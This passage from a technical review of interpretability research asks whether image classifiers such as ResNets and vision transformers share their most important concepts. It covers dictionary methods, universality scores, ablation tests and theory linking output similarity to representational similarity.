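
Important concepts in the ResNets were easier to predict even from the same ResNet's activations. Some of the long tail may therefore consist of concepts that are hard to predict from any activations, for example because they are active in very few patches. This makes the tail weaker evidence than it seems that networks share important concepts and differ in unimportant ones. In some of the vision transformers, certain important concepts were hard to predict even from the network's own activations. These would look unique in the main plots, which show the raw cross-model similarity. The drop from same-model to cross-model similarity, which the replacement test uses, is a fairer measure.

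Dictionary size also affects the pattern. RSVC finds disproportionately more dissimilar concepts with larger dictionaries, and splitting a logit among 20 concepts instead of 10 will usually make the average contribution smaller. A larger dictionary can therefore produce more concepts that are both dissimilar and unimportant, even when the networks stay the same.

The dictionaries don't fit all the networks equally well. The reported reconstruction errors were 176 for ResNet-18, 206 for ResNet-50, 927 for ViT-S and 1,651 for ViT-L. These errors aren't scaled by the size of the activations, so we can't tell from them which dictionary loses the largest share. Whatever a dictionary loses has no similarity or importance score. The ResNet dictionaries came from NMF and the transformer dictionaries from semi-NMF, so the different shapes of their plots could be due to the method as well as the architecture.

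### Changing the seed and the training data

Similarity scores are easier to interpret next to scores for networks that differ in a known way. Kondapaneni and colleagues fine-tuned DINO twice on the bird photographs with different random seeds, and the average concept similarity between the two versions was 0.89. Between DINO and MAE it was 0.80 with either seed, so the choice of pretraining made more difference than the fine-tuning seed. However, both DINO versions started from the same pretrained weights. Two DINO networks pretrained separately might be less alike, in which case less of the gap would be due to the training method.

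They also trained several versions of a ResNet-18 and compared each with the same base network, which was trained only on the bird photographs and classified 34 per cent of them correctly.

| Change to the training | Accuracy of the changed network | Accuracy of the base network on the same task | Dissimilar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another random seed | – | – | Few |
| 169 classes of waterbirds left out | 25% | 34% | Slightly more |
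| Photographs of cars added | 37% | 26% | Many more |
| Pretraining on ImageNet | – | – | The most |

If a network had not learned some of the classes, the researchers kept its earlier layers fixed and trained a new final layer on all the classes.

The waterbird result is the most relevant to importance, because accuracy fell by 9 percentage points while the number of dissimilar concepts rose only slightly. The few concepts that changed may have been important, or small changes in many concepts may have added up, as in the explanation based on medium similarity and medium importance. The missing details could also lie in the residual, since ten concepts per class may not capture what separates two similar ducks. In any case, the number of dissimilar concepts is a poor predictor of how much worse a classifier will be.

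Adding cars made each network worse at predicting the other's concepts. The network trained on cars had a concept for the racing stripe of a Shelby Mustang, which the base network sometimes confused with the colour blue. The base network's own car concepts seemed to respond to cars of a particular colour, such as orange or yellow, rather than a particular model. It also had concepts from bird classes that the other network couldn't predict, but these were hard to interpret. Kondapaneni and colleagues chose the car examples partly because they were easy to interpret and replacing them changed the output, so the examples show that important differences exist but not how common they are.

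### Importance in a shared dictionary

Thasarathan and colleagues found a much clearer link with their universal sparse autoencoder, and concluded that the most important concepts are also highly universal. They measured importance by energy:

energy = ‖ū_k v_k‖²

Here ū_k is the average coefficient of concept k. Energy measures how much a concept contributes to rebuilding the activations. It doesn't involve class weights, and two of the three networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, weren't trained as classifiers. In the toy example, energy would rank grass above stripes, although grass added much less to the zebra logit.

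The measure of sharing was the number of patches on which a concept was active in all three networks. The correlation between this number and energy was 0.63. Among concepts with more than 1,000 such patches, it was 0.89.

Both measures grow with how often a concept is active, so they could correlate even if the networks agreed no more often than chance. Suppose there are a million patches, and each network activates its concepts independently of the others. A concept active on half the patches in each network will be active in all three on about 125,000 patches. A concept active on 1 per cent of the patches in each network will be active in all three on about one patch. If the two concepts are equally strong when active and their directions have the same length, the more common one also has 2,500 times the energy.

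Looking only at concepts with many shared patches doesn't solve this problem. A better test would compare concepts that are active equally often and measure how far their agreement exceeds chance.

Thasarathan and colleagues offer some further evidence that the shared concepts are real. The 1,000 concepts that were most often active in the networks at the same time were also more likely to appear in autoencoders trained on each network separately. But common concepts may be easier for any autoencoder to learn. The universal autoencoder may also create some of the apparent disagreements between networks. Nasiri-Sarvi and Rivaz argue that it aligns its concepts only loosely, so one concept can be active inconsistently across networks.

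### Shared dimensions across 162 networks

Mahner and colleagues used a larger set of networks and found almost no link between how widely a dimension is shared and how important it is for reconstruction. Their universality score is the average squared cosine between a dimension's scores on the pictures and those of its match in each other network. They corrected the score for chance agreement by shuffling the pictures, because dimensions that are active on many pictures agree more often by chance.

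The researchers measured a dimension's importance by removing it and calculating how much less of the network's table of picture similarities the remaining dimensions explained. The rank correlation between importance and universality was 0.01 across all 8,100 dimensions, and the median correlation within individual networks was 0.08. So dimensions found in few other networks contributed about as much to the similarities as widely shared ones.

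This is better evidence than the correlation of 0.63, because the universality score accounts for chance and covers many more networks. The studies also differ in what they decompose, which is patch activations in one and similarities between whole pictures in the other. But both measure importance by reconstruction, so neither establishes whether a classifier's decisions depend more on shared concepts.

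Mahner and colleagues found that more universal dimensions tended to group pictures more consistently by object category (rank correlation 0.63). About 78 per cent of the variance in the most universal tenth of the dimensions was between categories, while about 71 per cent in the least universal tenth was within them. A classifier needs to tell categories apart, so the shared dimensions may well have more effect on labels, but this evidence is indirect. The study didn't test the effect with class weights, and networks with more universal dimensions weren't more accurate on ImageNet (correlation −0.04 across 101 networks).

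Universality was a better guide to similarity with biological vision. Networks with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques, with a correlation of 0.74, and human judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out, with a correlation of 0.76. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) similarly found that reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to human brain activity. A classifier might still need many other dimensions to distinguish similar classes, such as beagles and foxhounds.

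Output effects have been measured more directly in language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) compared removing all the universal neurons in a layer with removing all the others. Removing the universal ones increased the model's loss and changed its predictions more, especially in the first layer. This supports a link between sharing and importance for the output, although neurons in a language model differ greatly from concepts in an image classifier. Frequency could again explain part of the result, because removing neurons that are active more often would also tend to affect the output more.

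### When matching directions have different effects

Even two directions that match may not have the same effect. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with different random seeds on the same layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP. He paired their directions by cosine similarity, removed one direction of each pair from the activations, and then separately removed the other. A pair passed if the difference between the two resulting changes in the network's output was at most half the size of the first change.

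Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs, so the matches are far better than chance, although in some settings most fail.

A pair can fail because its coefficients differ even though its directions agree. For directions of length 1, the relative squared difference between what the two features add to the activations is

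1 + s² − 2s·a·b

where s is the ratio of the sizes of the coefficients, a is the cosine between the directions and b is the cosine between the coefficients across patches. If the coefficients are equally large, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.8, the difference is 0.48. Li's limit for passing, expressed as a squared difference, is 0.25. Applying that limit at the layer itself predicted the result at the output for all but 1.3 per cent of pairs at most, so this check is a cheap substitute for running the rest of the network.

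These networks output vectors, not class scores, so we can't tell from Li's results how many pairs would have the same effect on a label. But the results show why comparing directions isn't enough, even within a single network.

### Two classifiers with identical outputs

Theory gives a clear answer in one special case. Consider two classifiers whose penultimate layers have the same length M, with activations h and h′ and class weights w_c and w′_c. Leave out the constants b_c for simplicity. If both assign the same probabilities to every picture, their margins between any class a and a reference class 0 must also agree:

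h·(w_a − w_0) = h′·(w′_a − w′_0)

Take M such classes and make the weight differences the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′, and if L is invertible,

h = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀh′

The same matrix converts one network's activation into the other's for every picture. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) builds on this known result. The result requires diversity, meaning that the differences between class weights span all M dimensions, and so do the differences between activations.

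Under this condition, the two classifiers share every concept. If A is the conversion matrix, a direction v in the first network corresponds to A⁻¹v in the second, and the two directions have exactly the same effect on every margin. An unpenalised regression could predict any linear coefficient perfectly, whether or not the concept was important.

### Why nearly identical outputs are not enough

Real classifiers never have exactly the same outputs, so the result applies to them only if it holds approximately. Nielsen and colleagues proved that it doesn't when the closeness of outputs is measured by KL divergence.

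The proof starts with a network whose class weight vectors all have the same length ρ and point in different directions. Each picture's activation lies closest to the weight vector of its own class. A second network exchanges the weight vectors among the classes and moves each activation along with its class, keeping its length and its angle to the correct weight vector. As ρ grows, both networks become almost certain of the same labels, and the divergence between them approaches zero. The activations don't depend on ρ, so the difference between the two networks' activations stays the same.

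A two-dimensional example shows why no linear map can undo the exchange. If the classes are clusters arranged around a circle, an invertible linear map can rotate, stretch or reflect the circle, but it can't make "truck" and "horse" neighbours when other classes separate them on both sides. When Nielsen and colleagues increased ρ from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of activations are linear transformations of each other, stayed at about 0.001 or lower.

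Something similar happened when they trained a ResNet-18 twice on CIFAR-10 with only two units in its penultimate layer. The truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters in one network, but between the automobile and horse clusters in the other. The networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

This shows that two networks can perform equally well with different activations. Their outputs were not nearly identical, since the divergence between the networks was about 1.1, higher than at the start of the simulation. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also limits which classes can be next to each other, while a layer with hundreds of dimensions has much more room. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs and activations.

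Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found that comparing logits gives a better guarantee. Let d² be the average squared distance between the logits of two networks, after subtracting each picture's average logit. Then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ)

where μ is the variance of the logits in the direction where they vary least, among the M directions that the activations can produce. If some direction in the layer barely affects the logits, μ is small and the guarantee is weak. Two networks can then differ in that direction at little cost to their logits. This is one precise sense in which similar classifiers have to share what matters to their outputs but can differ in the rest.

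The KL divergence bounds d² only if every class always has a probability of at least some minimum τ, and even then d² can be as large as 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 1,000 classes, τ can be at most 0.001, so this factor is at least 190,000. Nearly equal probabilities are therefore weak evidence that the logits of unlikely classes are close.

Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher network on bird images to recognise 33 classes. A linear classifier could also read 33 attributes, such as crest colour, from the teacher's activations. The researchers then trained student networks to imitate the teacher's outputs.

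| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute differences in logits | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared differences in logits | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would be right about 3 per cent of the time, so the first student lost almost all the attributes even though it classified the birds slightly better than its teacher. A concept that is easy to read from one classifier can be missing from another that does the same job, which suggests the label didn't depend on it. But the students trained on logits also matched the teacher's probabilities more closely than the first student did, so some of the loss may come from incomplete training rather than the choice of target.

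### Layers with more dimensions than classes

The diversity condition can't hold when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are classes. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet therefore fails it, because the 1,000 classes give at most 999 independent weight differences, too few to span the layer's 2,048 dimensions. A ResNet-18 can satisfy it because its layer has only 512 dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that the requirement may be restrictive for image classifiers with few classes.

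Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, showed what still holds without it. They wrote their theorem for language models, but it also covers classifiers of this form, including pairs whose layers have different lengths. If two networks have identical outputs, only the parts of their activations that affect the probabilities have to be linear transformations of each other. The rest can contain anything, such as the jellyfish content in the experiment with sports cars.

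Classifiers with identical outputs share the information that determines those outputs, but they need not share every important concept in a dictionary. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the final layer ignores the second. In the dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the coefficient of (1, 0) is the first neuron minus the second. The concept (1, 0) affects the margins, but its coefficient also depends on the ignored neuron. Another network with identical outputs only has to encode the equivalent of the first neuron, so it may be unable to predict that coefficient. The concept would then look important and unique even though the two classifiers never disagree.

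The problem disappears with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coefficient of (1, 0) is then the first neuron's activation, which both networks share. The private information goes to (0, 1), which has no effect. Whether important concepts are shared can therefore depend on the choice of dictionary, even when the networks stay the same.

### What similarity says about importance

Evidence from image classifiers suggests at most a loose tendency for classifiers to share important concepts, and some concepts they don't share can change the output. A similarity score alone therefore can't show how much a concept affects a label.

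Someone comparing two classifiers has to measure a concept's importance separately in each. In the first network, the concept's contribution to the margin between classes a and b is u_k v_k·(w_a − w_b). For the second, one can compute a pattern CAV from images where the concept is strong and images where it is weak. The dot product of this CAV with the second network's own w_a − w_b estimates whether the concept also affects that network's decision. If the concept is easy to predict from the second network's activations but this product is close to zero, the network contains the information but its final layer makes little use of it to choose between the two classes.
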